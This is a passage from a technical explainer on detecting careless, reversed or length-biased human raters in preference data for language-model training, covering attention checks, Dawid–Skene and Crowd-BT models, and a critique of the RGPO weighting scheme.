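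In pilot runs, many workers lacked a basic understanding of the instructions. Filtering out those who did badly on test questions didn't solve the problem, because it didn't teach anyone the rules. The researchers then introduced the rules one at a time, each with a practice question and immediate feedback. After that, workers had two attempts at a six-question quiz and received a $1 bonus for completing the training.

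The researchers also required workers to answer three simple test questions correctly, but some who passed still had gaps in their understanding. When workers later discussed harder questions in pairs, 18% of answer changes came from learning something about the rules. A rater can pass a quiz that covers each rule separately and still not know which rule applies to a difficult case.

An *instructional manipulation check* tests whether people read instructions at all. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced it in *Instructional manipulation checks*. The check looks like any other survey question, but its text tells people to ignore the usual answer options and do something else, such as click on the title. In their first experiment, 46% of 213 participants failed. Lundmark (2025) reports in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding* that 40% of 194,433 respondents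 in larger online surveys failed an attention check, and that the rate varied widely between studies.

People who fail such a check also seem more likely to miss a reversed question. Oppenheimer and colleagues gave participants a personality questionnaire in which some items had the opposite meaning to the others, so a consistent person who agreed with one kind should disagree with the other. The correlation between the two was −0.57 among people who passed the check, but only −0.28 among those who failed.

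People who fail a check can still become useful participants. In a second experiment, Oppenheimer and colleagues made people repeat the check until they passed. Of the 50 who failed at first, 35 passed on the second try. Once they had passed, those who had failed at first responded to a small change in the wording of a question much as everyone else did. In the first experiment, where nobody had to try again, people who failed showed no such response.

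The check takes about 25 seconds, but it can reveal only misreadings caused by not reading the instructions. A rater who reads every word but understands "helpful" as "supportive" will pass. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, also cite earlier findings that the check makes people more attentive and systematic in the tasks that follow. Labels given just after a check may therefore be better than the rater's usual work.

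### Repeated comparisons

A developer can repeat any ordinary comparison to check a rater, because the check doesn't require a known answer. Each repeat uses one more label. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer learns more about a rater's attentiveness from these repeats than from the same number of expert checks.

They assume that a rater judges a fraction η of comparisons carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Even careful raters sometimes change their minds, which the model represents with a number δ between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is then

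1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

The probability that a rater agrees with an expert is (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how clearly the rater and the expert prefer the same responses. For a single comparison, c is 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful rater and the expert, respectively, would pick the first response. The formula uses the average of c over all comparisons.

Suppose p and q are both 70%, so that c is 0.16, and δ is 0.2.

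| Rater | Agrees with own earlier answer | Agrees with the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful (η = 1) | 90% | 58% |
| Careful 80% of the time (η = 0.8) | 82% | 56.4% |
| Always guesses (η = 0) | 50% | 50% |
| Always careful but reversed | 90% | 42% |

When attention drops from full to 80%, self-agreement falls by eight percentage points, but agreement with the expert falls by less than two. This is why expert checks need so many labels when most comparisons are close.

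The paper's model allows only careful answers and coin tosses, so it doesn't cover the last row. The self-consistency check therefore counts a reversed rater, or one who always judges length, as fully careful. Agreement with the expert separates the careful rater from the reversed one, but on comparisons this close a developer would need about 100 expert labels to keep both error rates at 5%. A few clear test comparisons would separate them with fewer labels.

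Changing something between the two showings makes a repeat more informative. If the responses swap sides, a rater who always picks the left-hand one will contradict themselves every time, whereas an exact repeat would have made them look consistent. A developer can also reverse the question, asking which response is better the first time and which is worse the second. A careful rater should give different answers, but one who overlooks the word "worse" will pick the same response twice. The developer can therefore detect the misreading without knowing in advance which response is better. A rater who always prefers the longer response will still pass this test, because they will pick the longer one as better and the shorter one as worse.

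Repeats work best when raters don't remember their first answer. Raters who recognise a pair may repeat their choice without judging it again, so a developer should leave time between the two showings and avoid memorable examples.

### Written reasons

A rater's explanation can reveal a misreading that the label alone would not. The tenth rater, for example, should have picked the more harmful response but picked the refusal to help with secret monitoring. If the rater writes "this one warns that it may be illegal", a reviewer can see that the rater has the question backwards. A comment such as "B goes into more depth" could suggest that a rater is judging length.

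Asking raters for reasons can add little time. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge whether web pages were relevant to a search and paste in two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. The judgements became more accurate even when the researchers ignored the excerpts, possibly because supplying them made people think harder. Having a second worker check and correct the first one's answer improved accuracy further.

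Reading free-form explanations takes longer than checking that a pasted sentence comes from the page, but the pasted sentence shows only which passage the rater noticed. A rater who misreads the instructions can still write a convincing reason. For example, someone who always picks the longer response may sincerely call it "more accurate and complete" because those are the criteria in the instructions.

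An experiment by Wu shows how easily people can justify a choice they didn't make. Fifty people recruited through the research platform Prolific each judged 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. On four trials, each person instead saw the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

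Participants raised no objection in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. The 18 objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 didn't object to any of their four swaps. One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's title, "the morning star", to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". The reasons people gave for swapped choices were about as long as those they gave for their real choices, and took about as long to write.

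The 91% is the share of swaps that participants didn't object to, and some participants had probably noticed without objecting. Language models coded the explanations and counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that this was not the response they had chosen, so complaints about the response's quality didn't count. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who hadn't objected to any swap at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also matched the response the person had originally chosen, so people had not always forgotten their real reasons.

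The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of how a rater made a choice, though it doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false. The page displayed only one response, which made it easy to find something to praise. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they commit to an answer. Keeping both responses in view might also help, but the experiment tested neither change.

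### Discussion between raters

When two raters disagree, a conversation may show whether one of them has misread the instructions. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, recruited 316 Mechanical Turk workers for two tasks. The tasks were to decide whether product reviews were sarcastic and whether a sentence said that someone had lived or died in a place. Groups of three, each with one dissenter, discussed a case in two rounds of online chat. Each worker then privately chose one of the two original answers or a third option, "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if all three workers chose the same original answer.

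Groups were less likely to resolve a case when members blamed the disagreement on personal taste, an unclear definition or contradictory evidence in the text. When groups reached agreement, workers sometimes said that the discussion had clarified the task or that someone had pointed out a detail they had missed. So if a rater changes an answer after a colleague quotes the instructions, the developer has reason to suspect that the rater had misread them. If two raters still disagree once both understand the rule, the cause is more likely to be an honest difference of opinion or an ambiguous instruction.

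This outcome is hard to interpret, however, because workers had a reason to settle. The researchers had offered them a 50-cent bonus for each case on which the whole group chose the correct answer. Still, dissenters did not simply give in, since groups that began with two people against one adopted the original majority's answer only about half the time. Groups could also agree on the wrong answer, especially when members thought the question required more expertise.

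Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 questions about people and places that had official answers. Workers who reconsidered their answers alone showed no detectable improvement, whether or not they learned that others disagreed, though these groups were smaller. This suggests that telling a misreader "others chose B" is not enough, and that someone needs to explain why.

Chen and colleagues also found that discussing questions in pairs raised workers' accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers read one opposing written argument and reconsidered. Each discussion took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average, compared with 14 seconds for the written argument. Discussions are also harder to schedule. Schaekermann and colleagues had workers return for four sessions in one day, and more than a fifth dropped out despite a bonus for completing all four.

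Agreement on one case may not change how a rater handles the next. On later questions about where people had lived, workers in Chen and colleagues' experiment scored 73.9% after discussions and 66.7% without any, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) addresses this by having a group write a guideline for similar cases instead of settling only the one at hand. A developer can compare the guideline with the original instructions to see whether the group has understood them. But these discussions start from a disagreement, so two raters who share a misreading have no reason to start one.

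## Estimating raters' error patterns without known answers

Test comparisons require someone who knows the right answers. When several raters judge the same comparisons, a developer can learn much of what a test would show by measuring how often they agree. This works only if the raters' mistakes are largely independent and most raters follow the instructions.

### What agreement reveals

In the example with ten raters, nine never made a mistake, so the reversed rater agreed with nobody. Real raters make mistakes. Suppose that A and B are each the better response half the time, and that two raters pick the better one with probabilities p and q. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

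agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 + (2p − 1)(2q − 1)) / 2.

| | 80% accurate | Guessing (50%) | Reversed (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| Guessing (50%) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Reversed (20%) | 32% | 50% | 68% |

How often an accurate rater agrees with a colleague depends heavily on whether the colleague is accurate, guessing or reversed. About 20 shared comparisons are enough to tell a reversed colleague from an accurate one with a 5% chance of error either way, but telling a reversed colleague from a guesser takes about 80.

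The formula can also be used to estimate accuracy from agreement. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a rater of equal ability who reversed the labels would have agreed with them only 27% of the time.

Two raters alone are not enough to find out who is accurate. Agreement of 68% fits two raters who are each right 80% of the time, but it also fits one who is always right and one who is right 68% of the time. A third rater settles this. Write a = 2p − 1 for each rater's advantage over guessing, and c = 2 × agreement − 1 for each pair. Then c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and similarly for the other pairs, so

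a₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree 68% of the time, and rater 3 agrees with each of them 32% of the time. The three values of c are then 0.36, −0.36 and −0.36, which makes a₁² equal to 0.36. Either raters 1 and 2 are each right 80% of the time and rater 3 is right 20% of the time, or raters 1 and 2 are each right 20% of the time and rater 3 is right 80% of the time. Agreement rates alone cannot determine which is correct.

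### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved a more general version of this problem for patient records, where several people may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model allows any number of possible answers and gives each rater a *confusion matrix*, a table showing how likely the rater is to give each answer for each true answer. When raters choose between two responses, the table has two rows.

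| | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 20% | 80% |
| B is better | 80% | 20% |

These are the probabilities for a reversed rater. An accurate rater's table has its large probabilities on the diagonal, where the pick matches the better response. If a rater always picks the left-hand response, the table's two rows are identical.

The model assumes that raters make independent mistakes once the true label is fixed. If πₜ is the share of comparisons with true label t, and Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that rater j gives label k when the truth is t, then

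P(t | votes) ∝ πₜ × C₁(t, vote₁) × C₂(t, vote₂) × …

For example, three raters with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 20% might vote A, B and B. If A is better, the first rater is right, the second is wrong and the reversed rater is wrong as usual, with a combined probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. If B is better, the probability of these votes is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032. With A and B equally likely beforehand, the probability that A is better is 0.128 / 0.160, or 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

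Over many comparisons, a majority vote among these three raters picks the better response 70% of the time, while the model picks it 90% of the time. The model effectively flips the reversed rater's votes, which gives it three raters who are each right 80% of the time.

To do this, it needs the confusion matrices, and to measure those, it needs the true labels. Dawid and Skene used an algorithm called *expectation–maximization* (EM), which alternates between the two:

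1. Guess the true labels, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix as if those labels were correct.
3. Use the matrices to calculate how likely each label is to be true for each comparison.
4. Return to step 2, counting each comparison partly towards each possible label in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers settle.

Step 2 calculates the entry for how often a rater picks B when A is better. It sums the probability that A is better over the comparisons where the rater picked B, then divides by the sum of that probability over all the rater's comparisons.

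The table follows the algorithm for the three raters above, assuming a very large number of comparisons and a single accuracy for each rater.

| | Estimated accuracy of the two accurate raters | Estimated accuracy of the reversed rater |
|---|---|---|
| From majority votes | 84% | 48% |
| After one more round | 82% | 32% |
| After two | 81% | 26% |
| After three | 81% | 23% |
| Eventually | 80% | 20% |

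A developer who stopped at the first row would mistake the reversed rater for one who was guessing. The rater's own votes help decide the majority, so comparing the two makes the reversal look much milder than it is. Later rounds give the rater's votes less weight, then start counting them in the opposite direction.

Each round fits the votes at least as well as the one before, which is why Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure". But it can stop at a solution that is better than similar solutions without being the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

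### The mirror image

Suppose two of the three raters are reversed and one is accurate. The agreement rates are still 68%, 32% and 32%, and every combination of votes is as common as before. In general, if a developer swaps "A is better" and "B is better" throughout the solution and swaps the rows of every rater's matrix, the new solution fits the votes equally well, so more labels from the same raters can't rule it out.

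A developer usually chooses between the two solutions by assuming that most raters are more accurate than chance. Starting from majority votes builds this assumption into the algorithm. If six of ten equally able raters have reversed the instruction, the algorithm will normally classify the other four as reversed and flip their labels, even though those four read the instruction correctly.

A few known answers can replace the assumption. If the algorithm's labels are 90% correct in one solution, they are 10% correct in its mirror image. A developer who has five comparisons with known answers for the whole dataset, and picks the solution that gets at least three right, will choose wrongly less than 1% of the time. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis offered software that estimates workers' error rates and accepts known answers alongside the workers' labels.

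The method also fails if too few comparisons are judged by more than one rater. In a dataset with one label per comparison and no other information about the responses, any set of accuracies fits the labels equally well. MultiPref is much better suited to the method. It has about 41,800 labels from 227 raters, and the average rater judged 184 comparisons, each of which three other raters also judged. A developer who pays for a second label on only some comparisons should vary which raters are paired, because if a rater is always paired with the same colleague, there is no third rater to help show which of them is right when they disagree.

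The independence assumption is rarely exactly true. Raters tend to make errors on the same difficult comparisons, and if several misread the instructions in the same way, the model can overestimate their accuracy because they agree.

### Separating reversed raters from guessers

For a choice between two responses, a rater's confusion matrix contains only two free numbers. Let α be the probability that the rater picks A when A is better, and β the probability that they pick B when B is better. If a rater's choices have nothing to do with quality, they pick A equally often in both cases, so α = 1 − β. Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, call such a rater a spammer and define a score that is zero for exactly these raters:

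S = (α + β − 1)².

| Rater | α | β | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.36 |
| Reversed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.36 |
| Guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks A | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Reversed, with no slips | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Raykar and Yu's score ranks raters who reverse the labels level with accurate raters, because anyone who knows about the reversal can learn just as much from their votes. Ranking by accuracy would put them last, below people who never read the responses. For three or more labels, the score measures how much the rows of the confusion matrix differ from one another.

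In a simulation with 500 items, ten good annotators, ten spammers and ten "malicious" annotators who tended to flip their labels, the score ranked all ten spammers below the other twenty annotators. It mixed the good and malicious annotators together at the top.

Squaring gives the accurate rater and the reversed rater the same score, so a developer cannot use the score to identify who needs the instruction repeated. The developer can instead check the sign of α + β − 1 before squaring, which is 0.6 for the accurate rater and −0.6 for the reversed one.

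Squaring also inflates the scores of annotators with few labels. Annotators who guess on five comparisons where A is better and five where B is better score 0.1 on average instead of zero, because chance deviations in either direction raise the squared score. To correct for this, Raykar and Yu recalculate the score on 100 random resamples of the data and rank each annotator by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval. An annotator with few labels has a wide interval and therefore a low rank.

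### Bias that a developer can undo

Ipeirotis, Provost and Wang (2010), in *Quality Management on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, made a similar distinction between errors that a buyer of labels can and can't recover from. They argued that existing methods misjudged workers by failing to separate the two.

In his presentation, Ipeirotis illustrates the difference with a task in which people rated websites as suitable for general audiences (G), parental guidance (PG), restricted (R) or pornographic (X). In his example, 85% of the sites are G and each of the other categories makes up 5%. A spammer who marks every site G has an error rate of only 15%. The chief executive of AdSafe, an advertising-technology company, rates 80% of the G sites as PG and all the PG sites as R, which gives an error rate of 73%.

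The executive's ratings are nevertheless far more useful. Every site the executive rates G or PG is really G, and every site rated X is really X. Only an R rating is ambiguous, since half of those sites are really PG. A buyer who knew this could translate the ratings and get 95% of the sites right. The buyer couldn't reduce the spammer's 15% error rate, because the spammer gives every site the same rating.

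This is most like the *shifted scale* misreading. A developer can recover some of the information by learning what a particular rater usually means by "much better".

To turn this into a score, Ipeirotis replaces each label with the probabilities of the possible true labels, given who assigned it. He then calculates how often a guess drawn from those probabilities would be wrong, and compares the result with the same figure for a spammer:

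quality = 1 − (worker's expected cost) / (spammer's expected cost).

When a reversed rater who is right 20% of the time picks A, the correct label has a 20% chance of being A and an 80% chance of being B, so the expected cost is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A spammer's expected cost is 0.5, so the reversed rater's quality is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36, the same as Raykar and Yu's score. The two measures can differ when one label is more common than the other. Ipeirotis's version also lets a buyer assign higher costs to some mistakes, such as showing an advertisement on a pornographic site.

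In the website example, if the "true" categories came from the crowd's votes, the executive's 73% error rate would only measure how often the executive disagreed with the crowd. The executive, who ran the company, might have been applying the intended standard while everyone else was too lenient. A developer who wants raters to stand in for the company should therefore include some of the company's own labels before translating anyone's answers.

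### Adding raters to the Bradley–Terry model

The Dawid–Skene model ignores how close a comparison is. A rater who picks the slightly worse of two good answers loses as much credit as one who picks nonsense over a correct answer. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, addressed this with Crowd-BT, which adds a parameter for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model. If Δ is the gap between the scores of responses A and B, rater k picks A with probability

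P = ηₖσ(Δ) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−Δ).

This applies the earlier formula, for a dataset in which a share of raters is reversed, to one rater at a time. With η = 1, the rater follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With η = 0.5, P is always one half, so the rater's votes have no effect on the scores. With η = 0, the rater prefers the worse response as consistently as a good rater prefers the better one, and the model counts each vote as a vote for the other response. Chen and colleagues mention misunderstood criteria as one possible reason for a value near zero.

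Picking the worse response in a close comparison barely lowers a rater's estimated η. If the gap is 0.4, a rater with η = 1 picks the better response 60% of the time and one with η = 0 picks it 40% of the time, so a single vote is weak evidence of which kind of rater cast it. If the gap is 3, the figures are 95% and 5%.

In a simulation, 100 raters of varying quality ranked 100 objects by comparing 400 pairs, with ten raters on each pair. Chen and colleagues started Crowd-BT either by assuming that every rater was perfect or by using each rater's results on five pairs with known answers. The table gives the share of all pairs of objects that ended up in the right order.

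| Average η | Ordinary Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, all raters assumed perfect at first | Crowd-BT, five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

In the last two rows, most raters are reversed. When Crowd-BT started from the assumption that all raters were reliable, its ranking was almost exactly reversed. Five pairs with known answers per rater were enough to prevent this. At an average of 0.50, neither direction has an expected majority, so the good result from the same starting assumption probably depended on a small surplus of correct votes in that sample.

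Chen and colleagues suggest that a buyer who has no experts can treat the answer to a pair as known if more than ten raters have judged it and at least 90% of them agree. This would help find a single rater who has reversed the instruction, but if most raters have reversed it, the "known" answers will be reversed too.

The gain on real data was smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. With the best setting they tried, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for ordinary Bradley–Terry. Most of the raters were good, and Crowd-BT estimated that about half were perfect, so there was little to correct.

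They also developed an algorithm to choose which rater should judge which pair next. It balances learning about the objects against learning about the raters, whom it can test with pairs whose order is already fairly certain. In a simulation without the incentive to learn about raters, accuracy rose quickly and then fell as the algorithm assigned too much work to bad raters. On the reading task, they report reaching 90% of the best accuracy with 3% of the labels. That is an accuracy of only about 63%, compared with 50% for coin tosses.

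### Models that cannot represent a reversal

Several alternatives to Crowd-BT can represent a rater who is unreliable, but not one whose preferences are consistently reversed. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares Crowd-BT with models that give each rater a precision parameter.

The paper describes raters with very low precision as contributing nearly random comparisons, which the models give little weight. A reversed rater's errors are consistent rather than random, so a precision that cannot fall below zero cannot represent them.

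Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model called BBQ, in which a rater judges properly with probability q and otherwise tosses a coin:

P = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)/2.

Substituting q = 2η − 1 turns BBQ's formula into Crowd-BT's, so BBQ is Crowd-BT with η restricted to values between 0.5 and 1. It therefore cannot describe a rater who reversed the question. The closest it can come is q = 0, which discards the rater's votes. Some raters in the researchers' data agreed with the final ranking less than half the time, and BBQ gave them low quality scores. A developer who saw only those scores could not tell raters who had reversed the question from raters who were guessing.

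The restriction may help when each rater provides few labels. In a study of 28 image-compression models, Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the raters and checked how often each method identified the best model. With raters who had each judged fewer than 40 pairs and had not all passed a screening test, BBQ succeeded 99% of the time and Crowd-BT 85%. A rater who guesses at random has about a 13% chance of agreeing with the consensus on 16 or fewer of 40 pairs. Crowd-BT could then mistake the guesser for a partly reversed rater and treat some of the random answers as evidence for the opposite choice.

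The comparison has limits. Aczel and colleagues used a Google implementation of Crowd-BT that they describe as simplified. The two methods also fit the data differently, and their overall rankings were almost equally accurate. The researchers disclose that two of them worked for a company that sells this kind of analysis and funded the study.

### Using the content of the responses

Crowd-BT can estimate a rater's reliability even from pairs that nobody else has judged, if other raters have compared the same objects with other objects. This rarely helps with preference data, where a response often appears in only one pair.

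A model that scores responses by their content can help estimate raters' error rates when the correct answers are unknown. In *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators*, Gupta and Narayanan (2018) assume that the true order of two objects depends on their measurable features, and that each rater flips that order with their own fixed probability. They use an EM algorithm to estimate the features' importance and the flipping probabilities together. The algorithm combines the raters' votes with a prediction from the features to estimate which object is better. They also describe a version in which the probability of flipping varies with the pair.

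A developer could do something similar by adding Crowd-BT's rater parameter to the loss of a preference model:

loss = −log[ηₖσ(Δ) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−Δ)], where Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected).

If a rater's choices repeatedly contradict what the model has learned from everyone else, lowering ηₖ reduces the loss. The developer needs to know which rater made each choice, and different raters must judge similar material. If a reversed rater labels all the Portuguese conversations, the model can learn the reversal instead of lowering that rater's η.

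Gupta and Narayanan's method also leaves the mirror-image problem unsolved. Reversing every score and replacing every η with 1 − η does not change the loss, and the algorithm starts from random values, so nothing in the method favours the correct direction over its opposite.

### How much these models improve on a majority vote

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared majority voting with ten other ways of combining labels on 19 crowdsourced datasets. The tasks included judging sentiment, recognising dog breeds and deciding whether web pages were relevant to a search. Majority voting was right 82.0% of the time on average and the Dawid–Skene model 83.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A Bayesian version of Dawid–Skene reached 83.5%, which also fell short of the usual 5% threshold. (The paper's introduction says that methods based on confusion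 matrices had lower average accuracy than majority voting, but its results show this for only one of the five.)

Li and colleagues give two reasons why confusion matrices sometimes did badly. First, a task with five possible labels requires estimating 20 numbers per rater, and many raters had not provided enough labels for that. Second, when one label was rare, there were few examples of how anyone treated it. The matrices worked well on three datasets where raters handled some labels very differently from others. Most of the datasets also had five or more labels per item from mostly good raters, and a majority vote is hardest to beat under those conditions.

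Error patterns may be easier to estimate in preference data because a choice between two responses involves only two error rates per rater, or six if ties count as a third label. But developers often collect fewer than five labels per comparison, which leaves less evidence about each rater and makes the majority label less reliable.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether a method can find a reversed rater. Suppose three raters judge each comparison, and that reversed raters are right 20% of the time and all others are right 80% of the time.

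| Share of raters reversed | Majority vote | Model that knows every rater's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| 1% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 83.2% | 89.6% |

If one rater in a hundred gives reversed labels, even a perfect model improves label accuracy by less than one percentage point, but the developer could still use it to identify which raters to contact.

Li and colleagues' own method matched the highest average accuracy, 83.5%, and significantly outperformed majority voting, but it cannot represent a reversed rater. It weights each rater roughly by the inverse of their error rate. A rater who is wrong 20% of the time gets a weight of about 5, and a reversed rater who is wrong 80% of the time gets about 1.25, so the reversed rater's vote still counts in favour of the response they picked. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that adversarial workers are rare and that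 platforms mostly filter them out by their work history. The argument is weaker for honest misreadings, because a rater with an excellent record can misread the instructions for a new task.

### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to training language models in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has two stages.

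In the first stage, RGPO treats each vote as a preference for A, a preference for B or a tie, and estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater with the EM algorithm. It then gives each comparison its most probable label and drops the ties.

The second stage decides how much each remaining comparison should count in training. RGPO reduces every rater's matrix to one reliability score, q, which is the average of the three numbers on the diagonal. Among the raters who did not vote for a tie, it adds up the scores of those who picked A and divides by the total to get a share P, and then calculates

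s = 1 − H(P), where H(P) = −P log₂P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

The value of s is 1 if everyone picked the same response and 0 if the reliability scores are evenly split. RGPO then multiplies the comparison's training loss by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), where λ is a setting that Huang and colleagues usually left at 1. With λ at 1, the multiplier ranges from 0.50 to 0.88, so an evenly split comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

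#### What the score does to a reversed rater

The first stage uses the full confusion matrix, so it can count a reversed rater's votes as evidence for the opposite answer. The second stage uses only the average of the diagonal, which measures how often the rater is right, so it cannot make this correction. If we ignore ties for simplicity, the three raters from before, with accuracies of 80%, 80% and 20%, have reliability scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2.

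| Votes (the third rater is reversed) | Label from the first stage | Probability that the label is right | s | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | A | 80% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| A, A, B | A | 98% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| A, B, B | A | 80% | 0.01 | 0.50 |

The middle row has the strongest evidence for A, because both accurate raters pick A and the reversed rater picks B. RGPO gives this comparison less weight than the unanimous one, in which the reversed rater's vote for A is evidence against A. The first and last rows have the same probability of being right, but one gets nearly the largest possible multiplier and the other nearly the smallest.

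The reliability score therefore discards the information in a reversed rater's votes and counts those votes in the wrong direction. In this example, a rater who guesses would have a score of 0.5 and so more influence than the reversed rater, despite providing no information. If only one rater expresses a preference, s is 1 however unreliable that rater is, because RGPO divides that rater's score by itself.

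The first stage already calculates the probability that each label is right, and using that probability for P would remove the problem. The values of s would then be 0.28, 0.89 and 0.28.

#### Datasets and results

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on MultiPref and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. For each combination, they compared RGPO's labels and weights with a simple pooling of the votes, using win rates against GPT-4 models on the AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard benchmarks.

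RGPO had the higher win rate in 32 of 36 comparisons. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the Arena-Hard win rate from 43.7% to 46.6% and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. Some of the largest gains came where training without RGPO had made the model worse. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone reduced Llama's Arena-Hard win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO, the rate was 26.1%, still lower than before training.

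Most of the benefit seems to come from the first stage. With the new labels but no weights, the DPO-trained Llama model reached 37.5% on the length-adjusted measure, about 70% of the way from ordinary DPO to full RGPO. It reached only 35.8% with weights but no new labels, and scored lower on Arena-Hard than with ordinary DPO. The flaw in the reliability score may therefore have done little harm in these experiments, especially if few raters were reversed.

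It is less clear that the first stage helped by identifying unreliable raters. That stage classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for simple pooling, so RGPO trained on 7,424 comparisons instead of 9,177. Dropping comparisons with nearly even votes could improve training by itself. Huang and colleagues tested a related explanation by discarding labels that raters had marked as uncertain or as guesses, and found smaller gains. But this removed only 4% of the labels, whereas RGPO removed 19% of the comparisons. A fairer test would drop as many comparisons as RGPO did, starting with those whose votes were most evenly split.

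The smaller dataset also explains why training with RGPO reportedly took about 19% less time per pass through the data, since the number of comparisons fell by the same percentage. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the faster training to cleaner data and better weighting.

The HelpSteer2 results raise further doubt about what RGPO learns. That dataset has no rater identities, so Huang and colleagues treated each label's position in the record as a rater. The first labels all belonged to "rater" 0, the second to "rater" 1, and so on up to six. They acknowledge that these are not real raters, but point out that the positions differ in average score and in the gap between two responses' scores. RGPO still improved most results, but it could not have traced a misreading to an individual, because each position may combine the work of many people.

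MultiPref identifies its raters, and most had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labeled very few comparisons, according to Huang and colleagues. With three possible labels, a rater who guesses averages one third, and a reversed rater would normally score lower still. The average cannot distinguish a reversed rater from someone with too few labels, but the full matrix and the number of labels behind it often can. A reversed rater with enough labels would have large numbers in the two corners where the rater picks A when B is better and B when A is better.

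## Finding raters who apply the wrong criterion

A confusion matrix shows how often a rater is wrong, but not what the misjudged comparisons have in common. The error frequency is enough to find a reversal, which affects every comparison alike. But the matrix can miss a rater who judges length instead of accuracy, because that rater is wrong mainly when the two criteria lead to different choices.

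Suppose a rater picks the longer response 80% of the time, and the longer response is the right one under the instructions in 65% of comparisons. The rater's overall accuracy is

0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 59%.

| Rater | Longer response is right | Shorter response is right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges length | 80% | 20% | 59% |
| Judges accuracy but often guesses | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Judges accuracy carefully | 80% | 80% | 80% |

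The first two raters both agree with a careful rater about 55% of the time, and both get 0.03 on Raykar and Yu's spammer score, where a pure guesser gets 0. But if you know that the length rater judges by length, that rater's choices are as predictable as a careful rater's.

### A regression with weights for each rater

Test comparisons in which the longer response is less accurate would expose a rater who favors length over accuracy. A developer can also look for this pattern in ordinary labels, without known answers, by checking which features of the responses predict each rater's choices.

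The first step is to describe every comparison by the differences between its two responses. Software can count words, headings and list items, and a language model can mark which response hedges more or refuses the request. In the simplest coding, a feature xₖ is +1 if response A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal.

The developer then fits a logistic regression to all the labels:

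P(rater j picks A) = σ(Σₖ (βₖ + δⱼₖ)xₖ).

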